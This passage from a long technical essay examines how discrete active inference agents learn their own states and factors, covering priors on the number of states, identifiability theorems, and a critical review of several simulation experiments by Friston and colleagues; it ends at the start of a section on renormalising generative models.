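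ΔH expresses how many styles the researchers expect to exist. It resembles a problem in ecology, where someone who has found a certain number of species wants to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a new one. If there are N styles in total and the algorithm has found n of them, the rule takes the probability that the next image shows a familiar style to be p = n/N, so that

ΔH = ln p − ln(1 − p)

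The researchers set N = 128 for each digit. With 50 styles found, p is 0.39 and ΔH is −0.44, which favours a new style by 0.44 nats. ΔH is zero at 64 styles, and at 100 it is +1.27, which favours the current model. At 128 it becomes infinite, so a 129th style is impossible.

This term depends on how many states the model has, unlike the Chinese restaurant process, which depends on how many observations it has seen. The term also assumes that all styles are equally common. Friston and colleagues call the prior naive, and the mix of common and rare styles they found doesn't fit it. They justify 128 styles by calculating that about 880 images would make it 99.9% certain that every style had appeared. But 880 is the figure for any one particular style, and being that sure of all 128 would take about 1,500 images, which is still fewer than the 2,048 per digit they used.

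For the puzzle with the coloured balls, Friston and colleagues extend expected free energy to include information gain over models, and the agent uses this to choose its experiments. This gives it better data for selecting a structure, but none of the candidate structures adds a state. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to fit such selection into message passing on factor graphs, a common way of breaking inference into small local calculations.

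### What can be added, and when

The 2023 algorithm can add paths and whole factors as well as states. It takes observations in short sequences (pairs, in the paper's examples) because a single image can't show whether anything is moving.

The algorithm considers changes only to the factor it added last. While that factor has only a "stay" path, it can gain more states. Once the factor has at least two states, the algorithm can also add a path to it or open a new factor. After the factor gains a second path, it can gain more paths but no more states. Once the algorithm opens a new factor, the previous one can gain no more states or paths.

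A new factor always begins with two states and a "stay" path. The first state represents the conditions under which the agent learned everything so far, and the second represents whatever has just changed. For example, when the toy-game agent first encountered a second shape, the new factor's first state represented the old shape and its second state represented the new one.

These restrictions keep the search small, but they make the meaning of a factor depend on the order of events. Suppose the toy-game agent had seen a shape move when the shape had appeared in only five of the nine rows. Once the agent had added a path for that movement, the row factor could gain no more states. When the shape later appeared in a sixth row, the algorithm would have had to account for it with another path or a new factor. A reader might then find the rows split between two factors.

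### How finely the model divides the world

A designer can influence the number of states without choosing it. In the digit model, each new column of the likelihood table starts with a small count for every outcome. The researchers used 1/16 for the digits and 1/64 for another puzzle, and they say smaller counts make a model more impressionable.

The effect is easy to calculate for images made of black and white pixels. Suppose a style has seen just one image. With starting counts of 1/16, it gives each pixel a 94% chance of having the same colour in the next image. With 1/64 the chance is 98%, and with starting counts of 1 it is only 67%. A blank style gives every pixel 50%. If evidence alone decides, the second image joins the existing style as long as the share of pixels that differ stays below a certain limit:

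| Starting count | Largest share of pixels that can differ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 1/16 | 22% |
| 1/64 | 16% |

Two versions of the digit 8 that differ in 20% of their pixels would therefore share a style under a starting count of 1/16 but get separate styles under 1/64. The designer's choice of starting count determines how much variation a style allows.

In this example the starting count matters far more than the assumed total of N = 128 styles. With a count of 1/16, changing one pixel from a match to a mismatch moves the score 2.8 nats towards a new style. Doubling N to 256 when the model has found 50 styles moves the score by less than 1 nat. For most images the pixels would outweigh the assumed total, though it can still decide close cases, and the model can't add another style once n reaches N.

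The states are not arbitrary, because any of these settings will separate two groups of images that differ in most of their pixels. But the number of states depends on the settings, so the statement that a model "discovered" fifty ways of writing an 8 is incomplete without them.

Readers can test the learned states by running the algorithm again with different settings and checking which states remain. A division that appears across a wide range of settings is a better candidate for a name than one that appears only at a starting count of 1/64. States that keep splitting as the count falls may still help the agent to predict, but a reader would do better to name the group they came from.

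## What mathematics guarantees about the states that are found

Even if the same states appear under every setting, a quite different set might explain the data just as well. The hidden variables are identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine a single set of them, up to renaming. If they are not identifiable, a reader may carefully name factors that the agent could have replaced with others without predicting any worse.

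### Two codings of the same four scenes

Suppose an agent sees one object at a time, and each object is either a square or a circle and either red or blue. Shape and colour are independent, and each value has probability one half. The obvious model has one factor for shape and one for colour. Another model keeps shape but replaces colour with "shape XOR colour". If shape and colour are each coded as 0 or 1, XOR ("exclusive or") equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

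| Scene | Shape | Colour | Shape XOR colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR factor puts red squares with blue circles, and blue squares with red circles. There is no everyday word for that distinction, yet the agent loses nothing by using it. Each scene still has a probability of one quarter, and the two factors are still independent. The likelihood table has the same columns as before, except that the two columns for circles have changed places. If the Dirichlet prior is symmetric, with the same starting count in every cell, the order of the columns doesn't affect the evidence. The two models therefore have exactly equal evidence, however many snapshots the agent sees. (This takes the probability of each scene as known.)

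Some models differ only in how their factors and states are named. There are 24 ways to assign the four scenes to the four combinations of two bits. Swapping the two factors, or swapping the labels 0 and 1 within a factor, changes only the names, so the 24 assignments fall into three groups of eight. The three distinct models pair shape with colour, shape with XOR, and colour with XOR. A reader can undo a renaming by matching up the tables, but no relabelling of the XOR factor's two states will turn that factor into colour.

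The tie depends on the bits being fair. If 80% of objects of either shape are red, then the XOR bit is 0 for 80% of squares but only 20% of circles, so shape and XOR are no longer independent. Yeredor (2010) proved in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* that independent bits mixed by XOR are identifiable if and only if none of them is fair.

### What change over time adds

Now let the object change. At each step the shape flips with probability a, and the colour flips with probability b, independently of the shape. In the original model each factor can have its own transition table. The XOR bit, however, flips whenever exactly one of shape and colour flips, which ties it to both of them. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the chances are as follows:

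| Pair of factors | Chance that both flip | Chance if they flipped independently |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Shape and XOR | 0.080 | 0.026 |
| Colour and XOR | 0.180 | 0.052 |

Only the original pair factorises. A model that gave shape and XOR separate transition tables would lose about 0.073 nats of log evidence per step, or three nats after about 41 steps, ignoring any evidence lost in learning the tables.

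There are exceptions. Shape and XOR both flip when the shape changes and the colour doesn't, so for them to flip independently we need

a(1 − b) = a × ( a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) )

This holds only if a is 0 or 1, or if b is one half. If the colour flips half the time, its next value doesn't depend on its current one, so the agent learns no more from watching it change than from a series of separate snapshots. If the shape never changes, the colour and XOR bits always flip together, so either can serve as the second factor.

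In the toy game, movement similarly helps to separate position from shape, but only because the model gives each factor its own transition table. A model with one large table covering every move between the four scenes would fit equally well under all three codings. The designer has assumed that the right factors are the ones that change independently, and the data then determine which factors fit this assumption.

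The assumption is often sensible, but it can select states other than the ones a reader wants to know about. Many stairwells have a light with a switch on each of two floors. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, so its state is the XOR of the two switch positions. If people use the switches independently, the factorised coding has one factor for each switch and none for the light, even though most people would want to know about the light.

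### From observations to states

The example assumed that the agent could tell the four scenes apart. When observations are noisy, the agent first has to find the states. The main result on this problem is in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008). It covers a single hidden variable with r states and several observations that are independent of one another once the state is known. Pixels in a discrete active inference model are usually assumed to be independent in the same way.

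Two observations are not enough to determine the model's tables. With two hidden states and two black-or-white pixels, the model has five free numbers but the data supply only three, so many different tables fit perfectly. With three pixels, both counts are seven. But comparing the counts doesn't always show whether the data determine the tables. With three states and four pixels, the model has 14 free numbers and the data supply 15, yet infinitely many tables still fit.

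Allman and colleagues build on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three observations, which may each be a group of smaller ones. For each observation, let I be the largest number such that, among any I states, no state's predictions are a weighted combination of the others'. The tables are then unique, up to renaming the states, if

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

With two states, this only requires each of the three observations to have different probabilities under the two states. For black-or-white pixels, Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 pixels are enough for r states, where the brackets mean rounding up. So 5 pixels are enough for four states, and 17 are enough for the toy game's 243 scenes, whose grid has 81 pixels.

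This last guarantee is "generic", meaning that it can fail for some tables, but a randomly chosen table has zero probability of being one of them. It fails, for example, when two states have identical columns, because the data can't show how to divide the probability between them. Real measurements will rarely match an exception exactly, but artificial worlds might, because their designers tend to choose round numbers such as a flip probability of one half.

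In a hidden Markov model, the past, present and future are independent once the current state is known, so they can serve as the three observations in Kruskal's theorem. Allman and colleagues find that three consecutive observations are generically enough to identify the model when there are at least as many possible symbols as hidden states. With ten states and two symbols, their result requires 19 observations. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) extends the three-observation result to numerical measurements whose distributions can have almost any form.

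Older proofs for hidden Markov models require a nonsingular transition matrix, which rules out cases such as a hidden bit that flips half the time. Apart from such exceptions, *Generic identification of binary-valued hidden Markov processes* (2011) shows that a model with d hidden states has exactly d! equivalent versions, one for each way of numbering the states. This ambiguity is harmless, but anyone comparing two runs must match their states before drawing conclusions. *CliPS* (2026) describes ways to do this for Bayesian mixture models, in which labels can switch even within a single run.

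For the four coloured shapes, d! is 24, which counts the same 24 assignments as before, including the XOR codings. In a theorem about one hidden variable with four states, replacing colour with XOR only renumbers the states, so the guarantee covers the list of scenes but not the factors that make the list readable.

### From states to factors

The best-known result about factors is that neural networks trained only on unlabelled, unordered images cannot, in general, learn to give each cause of an image its own variable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this by showing that any set of independent continuous variables can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the joint distribution stays exactly the same.

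The simplest case is two independent, normally distributed variables with equal variance, such as an object's size and brightness. Their sum and difference, suitably scaled, are also independent and normally distributed. A network could therefore use "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness" and generate exactly the same images as a network that uses size and brightness separately.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, so a new run may not learn the same structure. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. However, the proof covers arbitrary data. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the researchers accept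 that real data may have structure that favours the right answer, and conclude that a method needs either supervision or built-in assumptions that suit the data.

Much of the work since then has been on extra information that removes the ambiguity. Even labels that don't name the factors can do this. Suppose the coloured shapes come from two factories, and the agent knows which factory made each object. The first makes mostly red objects, with equal numbers of squares and circles. The second makes mostly squares, with equal numbers of red and blue. If shape and colour are independent within each factory, the first factory rules out the pair of shape and XOR, and the second rules out colour and XOR.

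For continuous variables, using how they change over time can provide a similar guarantee. *TRACE* (2026) defines success as recovering each variable, though possibly in a different order and on a stretched scale. So even when the method works, a value such as 0.7 has no fixed meaning. Hierarchies are harder to recover in detail. A theorem in *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) guarantees recovery of each layer only as a block, so the variables within a layer may still be mixed together. The theorem also assumes smooth probability densities, which discrete states don't have.

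Discrete variables have an advantage here, according to *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026). A list of states has no scale to stretch, so fewer alternatives remain. The paper's proof covers K hidden bits that may influence one another, and it rules out the alternatives in three steps.

The first step uses Kruskal's theorem and leaves every renumbering of the joint states possible. The second step uses the pattern of links between factors and observations. Each observation depends on only some of the factors, and no factor may affect all the observations that another factor affects. After this step, only swaps of whole factors and of the labels within them remain. The last step rules out the label swaps by requiring an observation to be higher when all the factors linked to it are "on" than when any of them is "off". With two binary factors, the three steps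 leave 24, 8 and 2 alternatives. With three, they leave 40,320, 48 and 6.

The second step excludes XOR. If some sensors respond only to colour and others only to shape, then in the recoded model the colour sensors depend on both shape and XOR, because working out the colour takes both. Shape then affects every sensor that XOR affects, which breaks the rule. This is a good argument for giving an agent several kinds of observation, each with few causes.

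The toy game doesn't satisfy the rule, because all three factors (row, column and shape) affect each of its 81 pixels. The version of the theorem for factors with more than two states would require at least 21 observations, and the game has enough pixels, but that doesn't make up for the wrong pattern of links. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that still images would reveal the game's factors.

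*A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses, Polytomous Attributes* (Wayman, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with several factors that change over time. This makes it one of the closest models to a discrete active inference agent, though it has no actions. The paper's theorem requires, among other things, that every joint state can occur, that the transition tables have full rank (so no state is redundant as a predictor of the next), and that each factor directly affects at least two observations.

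Wayman and colleagues applied the model to 276 students who took an 18-question mathematics test three times. An earlier study had specified six skills and which questions needed each one. When Wayman and colleagues let the data determine the links instead, the model with six factors scored 9,523 on a measure of expected prediction error, compared with 11,438 for the links chosen by experts (lower is better). But one of the six factors had no clear direct effect on any question and mattered only in combination with others, which makes it hard to name as a skill and leaves doubt about whether the fitted model meets the theorem's requirement of direct effects.

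Active inference agents can also get information from their actions. Suppose the agent can repaint an object or reshape it. Under the original coding, each action changes one factor. Under shape and XOR, repainting changes only XOR, but reshaping changes both. An agent that could only repaint would have no reason to prefer either coding, so it needs both actions. *World Action Verifier* (2026) draws on a general result of this kind by Sébastien Lachapelle and others. If each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current state and action, and some further conditions hold, the variables are identifiable up to their order and a rescaling of each.

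Whether the states can be identified also depends on how the agent acts. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that the agent's actions must vary even when the state is the same. If it always does the same thing in a given state, nobody can separate the effect of the action from what would have happened anyway. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a simulated arm, whose state was identifiable when its movements covered the possibilities evenly, but not when a goal-directed policy kept it in a small part of its range. The toy-game agent explores early on, which should help, but once it only moves each shape to its target and leaves it there, further data will add little.

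If the agent has to infer paths as well as states, the meaning of the paths is open to the same doubts. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) learns a set of discrete codes for changes between video frames, and explicitly makes no claim that a code corresponds to one true action.

### How many states are there?

All the results on finding states assume that the number of states is known, but an agent that grows its own model has to find that number. With a nonparametric prior, even unlimited data may not be enough to find it. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) considers data from a fixed number of sources and a model based on the Chinese restaurant process or a related process. It proves that the posterior probability of the correct number does not converge to 1, even when the model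 has exactly the right form for each source. The proof covers essentially all discrete distributions and many continuous ones.

The reason is easiest to see when 1,000 observations come from a single source and α = 1. The grouping that puts one particular observation in its own state has 1/999 of the prior probability of the grouping that keeps all 1,000 together. But there are 1,000 such groupings, one for each observation, so their combined prior probability is slightly higher than that of the single group. The data may favour the single group, but only one observation is grouped differently, so that preference doesn't keep growing with the amount of data, and there is always a fair chance of a small extra state.

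Miller and Harrison regard this as a misuse of the model rather than a defect in it, because the predictions still converge to the truth in many cases. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) gives a stronger defence. If K sources generated the data, the number of occupied states grows in proportion to α times the logarithm of the number of observations (proved for large enough α), but the share of observations outside the K largest states shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of observations. A hundred times as much data would reduce that share roughly tenfold.

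With α fixed, more data only partly weakens the designer's influence. The data eventually determine the K large states, but α continues to affect the number of tiny ones. Ascolani concludes that the number of groups is a peculiar way to summarise a clustering, and notes earlier work in which a suitable prior on α corrects the count. But the new proof applies to continuous measurements whose sources differ only in location, and it assumes that the model uses the exact shape of each source's distribution. Neither condition holds for the digit model. These theorems also don't directly describe AXIOM, which assigns each observation once instead of computing the full posterior.

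The assumption about shape is crucial. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) offered a model that assumes a finite number of sources, with a prior on that number, as a remedy for the inconsistency, but warned that it would fail if the assumed shapes were wrong. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved that it does in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*. If the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed shapes, but such mixtures can approximate it as closely as one likes, then under mild conditions the posterior probability of any given finite number of sources goes to zero as data accumulate, because the model keeps adding components to compensate for the wrong shapes.

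In simulations, contaminating 1% of the data was enough to make the number of states found grow. With gene activity from mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types in a sample of 100 cells, but it found more and more as the sample grew towards 3,008 cells. Setting a maximum doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior typically settles at that maximum.

The theorem needs some care when applied to a discrete model, because the number of states can't grow forever. A grid of black and white pixels has only finitely many possible images, and a model with one state per image could match any distribution over them exactly. But for a nine-by-nine grid the limit is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ states, which is too large to be useful in practice.

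The same mechanism operates below that limit. The digit model treats pixels within a state as independent, but neighbouring pixels in real handwriting tend to match. Suppose two pixels are each black half the time and match 90% of the time. Splitting the state into a mostly black one and a mostly white one captures this correlation and gains about 0.37 nats per image. If the pixels match only 55% of the time, the gain is about 0.005 nats per image, so it takes 600 images to gain three nats, before subtracting the penalty for the extra state. With more data, weaker correlations are enough to justify an extra state.

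Extra states matter little to someone who only wants predictions. Two states that together describe one style of handwriting will predict the next image at least as well as a single state, and a few tiny states hardly affect the result. But extra states make the model harder for a person to read, because each one is another thing to name, and because the number of states may depend on how many images the agent saw as well as on the designer's settings.

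Ascolani's result gives some support to the common habit of interpreting the large states and ignoring the tiny ones. For the digit model, that would mean starting with the fifty or so common styles and treating the rare ones with suspicion. But large states can also be misleading if the model assumes the wrong shape for them. If it splits one style because the pixels are correlated, both halves may be large, and they may reappear in every run.

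## Simulations in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows how many ways there are to write an 8, so nobody can check whether a model has split one style into two. In a simulation, researchers write the program that generates the data, and can compare the agent's states with the ones in the program. Four papers on active inference report six experiments that allow at least a partial comparison of this kind:

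| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What the agent had to find | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One factor with eight slots | The features of each animal | 8 per learning task, 100 per reduction test |
| Rooms | All the factors and 12 candidate models | The colour of each room, and whether any rooms are the same | 120 agents |
| Digits | The digit in each training image | Writing styles | 1 |
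| Moving shapes | Lessons in a fixed order | Factors, states and paths | 1 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Lessons in a fixed order | Factors, states and paths | 1, tested on 100 problems |
| Coloured balls | Everything except the rule, and 81 candidate rules | The rule | 64 games |

Most of these worlds are tiny. The moving shapes can form 243 scenes, and there are only eight animals. The researchers also knew the answer when they chose the settings, the candidates and the training data, so it takes some care to work out how much of each success is due to the agent.

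### Sorting eight animals

Each animal in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* has its own combination of features, so each hidden state corresponds to exactly one pattern the agent can see, which makes the states easy to name. The hard part is sorting the patterns without help.

In training, the agent saw 2,000 animals and got no names or feedback. Smith and colleagues then switched off learning and tested it on 20 examples of each animal. The agent could name the species or give the safer answer, "bird" or "fish". They ran each version of the task eight times:

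| What the agent still had to learn | Accuracy after 2,000 animals |
|---|---|
| One fish | 100% |
| One bird and one fish | 98.75% on average |
| All four birds | 92.5% to 98.8% in six runs, 72.5% in two |
| Size and colour for all eight, already knowing wings from gills | 93% to 98% in seven runs, 84.4% in one |
| All eight from scratch | 81.2% on average, from 68.8% to 91.3% |

In the failures the researchers describe, the agent had merged two animals. In the poor runs with four birds, for example, it mistook parrots for hawks most of the time because it had learned a single state for large birds. That state's column in the likelihood table gives high probability to "big" and "wings" but does not clearly favour one colour. A reader could therefore correctly name the state "large bird", even though the model lacks the distinction between parrots and hawks.

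The agent's confidence was a poor guide to such gaps. When it started out able only to tell wings from gills, it began to name species after roughly 50 to 100 animals, but its accuracy kept rising over the next 1,000. It also often put new animals in different slots from those in the generating program, but this only changes the numbering and is harmless.

The agent did well at leaving unneeded slots empty. In one test, it already knew seven animals and saw only those for 80 trials, and the eighth slot stayed blank. Hawks then appeared for 20 trials, and the slot took on the right features. The result was the same when the agent knew four, five or six animals in advance.

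Finding the right number of kinds of animal from scratch was much harder. Smith and colleagues showed agents between two and seven kinds of animal, 250 times each. They then applied Bayesian model reduction to the counts of how often the agent had inferred each state, to see how many of the eight states the reduction would keep.

| Kinds of animal shown | Runs out of 100 that kept the right number | Most common wrong number |
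|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | 6 (31 runs) |
| 6 | 69 | 7 (18 runs) |
| 5 | 80 | 6 (16 runs) |
| 4 | 45 | 5 (30 runs) |
| 3 | 0 | 2 (89 runs) |
| 2 | 0 | 5 (57 runs) |

Even these figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because they reflect only the number of states. A model could reach the right number by merging two animals into one state and splitting a third across two.

The trouble seems to come from the learning that precedes reduction. When the researchers gave the agent the correct likelihood table and let it learn only how common each animal was, reduction found the right number every time. So reduction works well on states the agent has learned properly, but it can't repair a table in which two animals already share a column.

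Smith and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent failures may not be real ones, because the aim is to find a simple and accurate explanation of the data, and a process simpler than the true one might have produced the same data. They add that what counts as simple depends on the agent's priors.

*Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* raises a more basic objection. It argues that recent attempts to explain how brains could learn the structure of their models confuse structure learning with estimating parameters "in a fixed state space". This description fits the animal experiment, in which the table never changes size. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can use spare states well, but it can't show how an agent would come to have an animal factor or three kinds of feature.

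### When two rooms look the same

Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, built a world in which an agent might have good reason to merge states. It has 16 coloured rooms, each a four-by-four grid with a reward in one location. Rooms 2 and 15 have the same colour and reward location, and so do rooms 3 and 16, so an agent can distinguish only 14 rooms.

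Agents made four moves in each room and visited between 10 and 250 rooms in training. They started with the two factors, location and room identity, and with weak beliefs about where each room's reward might be, but had to learn which colour went with which room. After training, half of the 120 agents used model reduction to choose among 12 candidate tables before a final round of foraging, and the other half carried on with what they had learned.

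None of the 60 agents that used reduction chose the table with a separate colour for every room, which Neacsu and colleagues describe as the true one. Some treated each matching pair as one room. The most common choice, and the only one after 250 rooms, kept both rooms in a pair but gave each a 50% chance of producing either room's colour. Agents with less training differed. For example, one treated the first pair as room 15 and another treated it as room 2.

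The right answer isn't entirely clear. The paper describes the rooms in a pair as having the same colour, but it also describes a true mapping in which each room has its own colour. If the colours were the same, no agent could have learned to tell the pair apart, and it would be odd to count a separate colour for each room as the truth. If they differed, the agents missed a difference they could have observed.

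Agents that used reduction also collected more reward. They performed almost at their peak after visiting ten rooms, before they could have seen all 16. The candidates probably explain much of this. The four that the paper illustrates differ only in how they treat the two matching pairs, so they all contain the right colours for the other twelve rooms. An agent that picks any of them gets information about rooms it has never entered.

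Neacsu and colleagues also report that reduction greatly increased information gain, which they measure as the distance between the agent's initial and final beliefs about the table. But this distance grows whenever beliefs become more definite, whether or not they are correct, so it isn't evidence of recovery.

The researchers used the agents' initial beliefs about reward locations to keep the learned room numbers in line with the true ones. With random starting counts, an agent might have learned room 1 as "room 5", which would have made the tables harder to interpret. Matching the numbers is a sensible way to make an experiment readable, but an agent outside the laboratory wouldn't have its states numbered to match the world.

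### Compression or error?

In *Supervised structure learning*, Friston and colleagues say that a learned model is compressed, so it may differ from the model that generated the data. If two states of the generating program look alike and lead to the same things, the learned model can represent both with one state, which arguably makes it the better model.

The remark is correct, but it makes success harder to judge. If researchers can attribute every mismatch to compression, no comparison with the true model can count against the method. The obvious way to tell compression from error is to test prediction. Merging two states that behave identically does not make predictions worse, but an agent that merges parrots and hawks can no longer predict their colours. Its accuracy of 72.5% shows that it lost information the other runs kept.

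The paper's first experiment, on handwritten digits, measures predictive accuracy because there is no true list of styles to compare with. Friston and colleagues smoothed the images slightly and used the 512 most informative of the 784 pixels. The finished model correctly inferred the digit in about 96% of 10,000 new images. They note that the best machine-learning systems exceed 99%.

The score shows that the styles together cover most of the ways people write digits, but not that any one of them is a real style. Some results do look sensible, since the digit 1 has about 16 main styles and the digit 8 has the most. Low model evidence is also a useful warning that an image is unlike anything the model has learned. The model correctly classified all of the few thousand images with the highest evidence, and most of its mistakes were on images to which it assigned low probability.

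Pruning hardly changed the model. It removed 65,448 of 2,336,768 likelihood parameters (2.8%), and accuracy rose from 96.12% to 96.14%, or two more images out of 10,000. Log evidence improved by 5.53 nats per pixel. The removed parameters were evidently not needed, but a reader still has to read more than 97% of the table.

One reason Friston and colleagues give for the modest accuracy is that each style belongs to a single digit, and the model has no factors for slant, curvature or stroke width that apply to all ten. This also matters for legibility, because someone who works out that a certain style of 7 has a thick stroke learns nothing about the styles of 2.

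They also measured how much the predictions of 32 styles of each digit differed, and found that most of the variation lay in about five dimensions. This suggests that a few shared factors might describe the styles more compactly. Nobody has shown that those dimensions correspond to slant or thickness, and the algorithm could not turn them into factors.

### Lessons in the right order

The agent succeeded most clearly with the moving shapes, where it recovered exactly the rows, columns and shapes of the generating program, with all 21 states and seven paths. Friston and colleagues compared the learned and true likelihood tables as images and found them almost impossible to tell apart, but they give no numerical score.

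The agent built this structure from 19 of the 243 possible scenes, 17 with the first shape and one with each of the others. None of these scenes showed the first shape in the middle of the grid or either of the other two moving.

It then had to fill in the rest of the likelihood table by exploring. To record what a scene looks like, the agent needs to know which state it is in, but it normally infers the state from what it sees. Here it could use its transition tables instead. It knew where it had started and what each movement does, so it could keep track of its position even when the scenes were unfamiliar. Having the right factors helped, because the agent had learned movement separately from shape and didn't have to relearn it for each new shape.

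However, the factors depended on a strict curriculum. The lessons have to show every state of a factor at rest, and then every movement from every state, before the next factor can begin. Meanwhile, all earlier factors must stay in their first state and on their first path.

Friston and colleagues produced such lessons with a routine that takes a complete model as input and works through its factors one by one, so somebody must know the factors, states and paths before the agent's first lesson. They describe the result as "effectively duplicating a model" from observations alone, and call structure learning a problem of "structure teaching". The experiment shows that an agent can acquire a known structure from a good teacher, but not whether it could find an unknown one by itself.

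If the second shape first appeared in the middle of the grid instead of the top left corner, the algorithm would probably record that position as "row 1, column 1" for that shape, because it assumes that a new factor starts with the earlier ones in their first state. Every later position of the shape would be off by the same amount. Because the grid wraps around at the edges, the agent could still predict every movement and learn where the reward was. It would play as well as before, so its score would not reveal that "row 1" meant the top row for one shape and the middle row for the other. Someone who had named the rows by watching the first shape would be wrong about the second.

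Friston and colleagues argue that the world supplies much of the necessary order. Objects often stay still long enough for an agent to learn what they look like, and then move in regular ways. Friston and colleagues also point out that a model that received video frames in random order could never learn what motion is. But they acknowledge that their lessons require more order, including every possible movement of one object before the next object appears. Few natural scenes are that orderly. The paper reports no runs with a different or less complete order, so we don't know how quickly the learned factors would get worse as the order changed. It also reports only one set of starting counts for each task.

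### States that are easy to read and paths that aren't

In the paper's version of the Tower of Hanoi, three balls of different colours sit on three towers, and the player can move only the top ball of a tower. The agent sees nine positions, each either empty or holding a ball of a particular colour. It was trained first on every arrangement of the balls and then on every legal move.

This time the algorithm found a single factor, with one state for each arrangement, and seven paths. The text of the 2023 preprint gives the number of arrangements as 380, but the caption to its diagram gives 60. There are 60 distinct arrangements, because the balls can be in six orders and each order can be divided among the towers in ten ways. Friston and colleagues say their dynamic examples recover the factorial structure of hidden states. That description fits the shapes, but they explain that the rules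 for the towers don't allow a simple division into factors.

The states are easy to read one at a time, because each column of the likelihood table is a picture of the towers. The paths are harder to read. One is "stay", and a person would expect the other six to be the moves from one tower to another, such as left to middle, but Friston and colleagues report that the last two of those six transition tables were sparse. Each move is possible in 36 of the 60 arrangements, so if the paths were these moves, all six tables should have been about equally full after the lessons.

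That pattern would arise if the algorithm put each new move into the first path that had no entry yet for that arrangement. An arrangement allows two, four or six moves, depending on how many towers are occupied, so the first two moving paths would cover all 60 arrangements, the next two 42, and the last two only 6. If this is what happened, a path means something like "the fifth move found from here", which may be left to middle in one arrangement and right to left in another. The algorithm would have recovered the legal moves but grouped them in a way that nobody would choose.

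The agent still played well. It first explored by choosing the paths it knew least about, which filled the gaps in its transition tables. The researchers then gave it 100 problems that took one to five moves to solve, and it solved all of them when it planned five moves ahead. On the four-move problems, it succeeded about 40% of the time when planning two moves ahead and about 85% when planning four ahead. These scores show that its transition tables were accurate enough to plan with, but they don't depend on whether a path has a meaning that a person could put into words.

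### Choosing observations to test a rule

An agent can choose its own observations instead of relying on a teacher. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (first posted December 2025, published September 2026), Friston and colleagues let the agent in the three-ball puzzle decide where to look as well as which colour to choose, so that it could narrow down its 81 candidate rules.

The true rule depends on the colour of the centre ball. If that ball is green, the correct choice is green. If it is red, the correct choice is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball.

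At first the agent had no preference for being correct. It chose colours freely, because a wrong answer can eliminate candidates just as a right one can. After each trial it used model reduction to score the candidates against its tallies. Once the leading rule was 16 nats ahead of the rest (odds of about nine million to one), the agent adopted it and started trying to be correct. In the game the researchers illustrate, this abrupt change came on trial 18, and the agent made no more wrong choices.

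The agent found the true rule in 63 of 64 games, most often after about 14 trials and in the quickest games after nine. To find out how much its choice of observations contributed, Friston and colleagues repeated the same games with parts of the expected information gain removed:

- Without information gain about rules, the agent failed to find the rule in two more games.
- Without information gain about rules or about the probabilities in its tables, the average time to discovery rose from 19.4 to 28.5 trials, and the average score fell from 150 to 89.
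- Without any information gain, the agent failed in about half the games, and the average score fell to 51.

In the averages, a game in which the agent never found the rule counts as 64 trials. Seeking information clearly helps, but most of the benefit doesn't come from the new term for rules. The researchers suggest that this term matters mainly near the end, when only a few plausible rules remain.

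The comparison with the truth is unusually clear here. The researchers could check which candidate the agent had selected, and they measured the distance between its feedback table and the true one. That distance fell to zero when the agent adopted the right rule.

The agent failed in one of the 64 games, adopting a wrong rule after six trials even though its threshold required odds of nine million to one. If those odds had been accurate, an error in 64 games would have been extraordinarily unlikely, so the agent's approximate evidence must have badly overstated the odds in that game. Friston and colleagues compare the error to jumping to conclusions, a tendency that researchers have studied in people with schizophrenia. Someone inspecting the agent therefore can't conclude that a rule is right just because the agent is nearly certain of it.

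All 64 games used the same rule, which was one of the 81 candidates. The researchers don't simulate a game in which the true rule is missing from the list. If it were missing, the evidence score would still rank the candidates, and one might pass the threshold just by explaining the feedback less badly than the rest. The agent would then adopt a wrong rule, even though anyone could read it.

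## How a renormalising model builds its hierarchy, checked against its code

The agents in these simulations had worlds of at most a few hundred scenes. Even a short colour film has far too many possible frames for an agent to list in one table. Renormalising generative models (RGMs), which Friston and colleagues introduced in *From pixels to planning*, avoid this problem by stacking small discrete models. Each state at one level stands for a group of states at the level below and a short sequence of them. An RGM needs no curriculum because a program builds it directly from a recording, which takes seconds for the smaller examples.

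### The idea from physics

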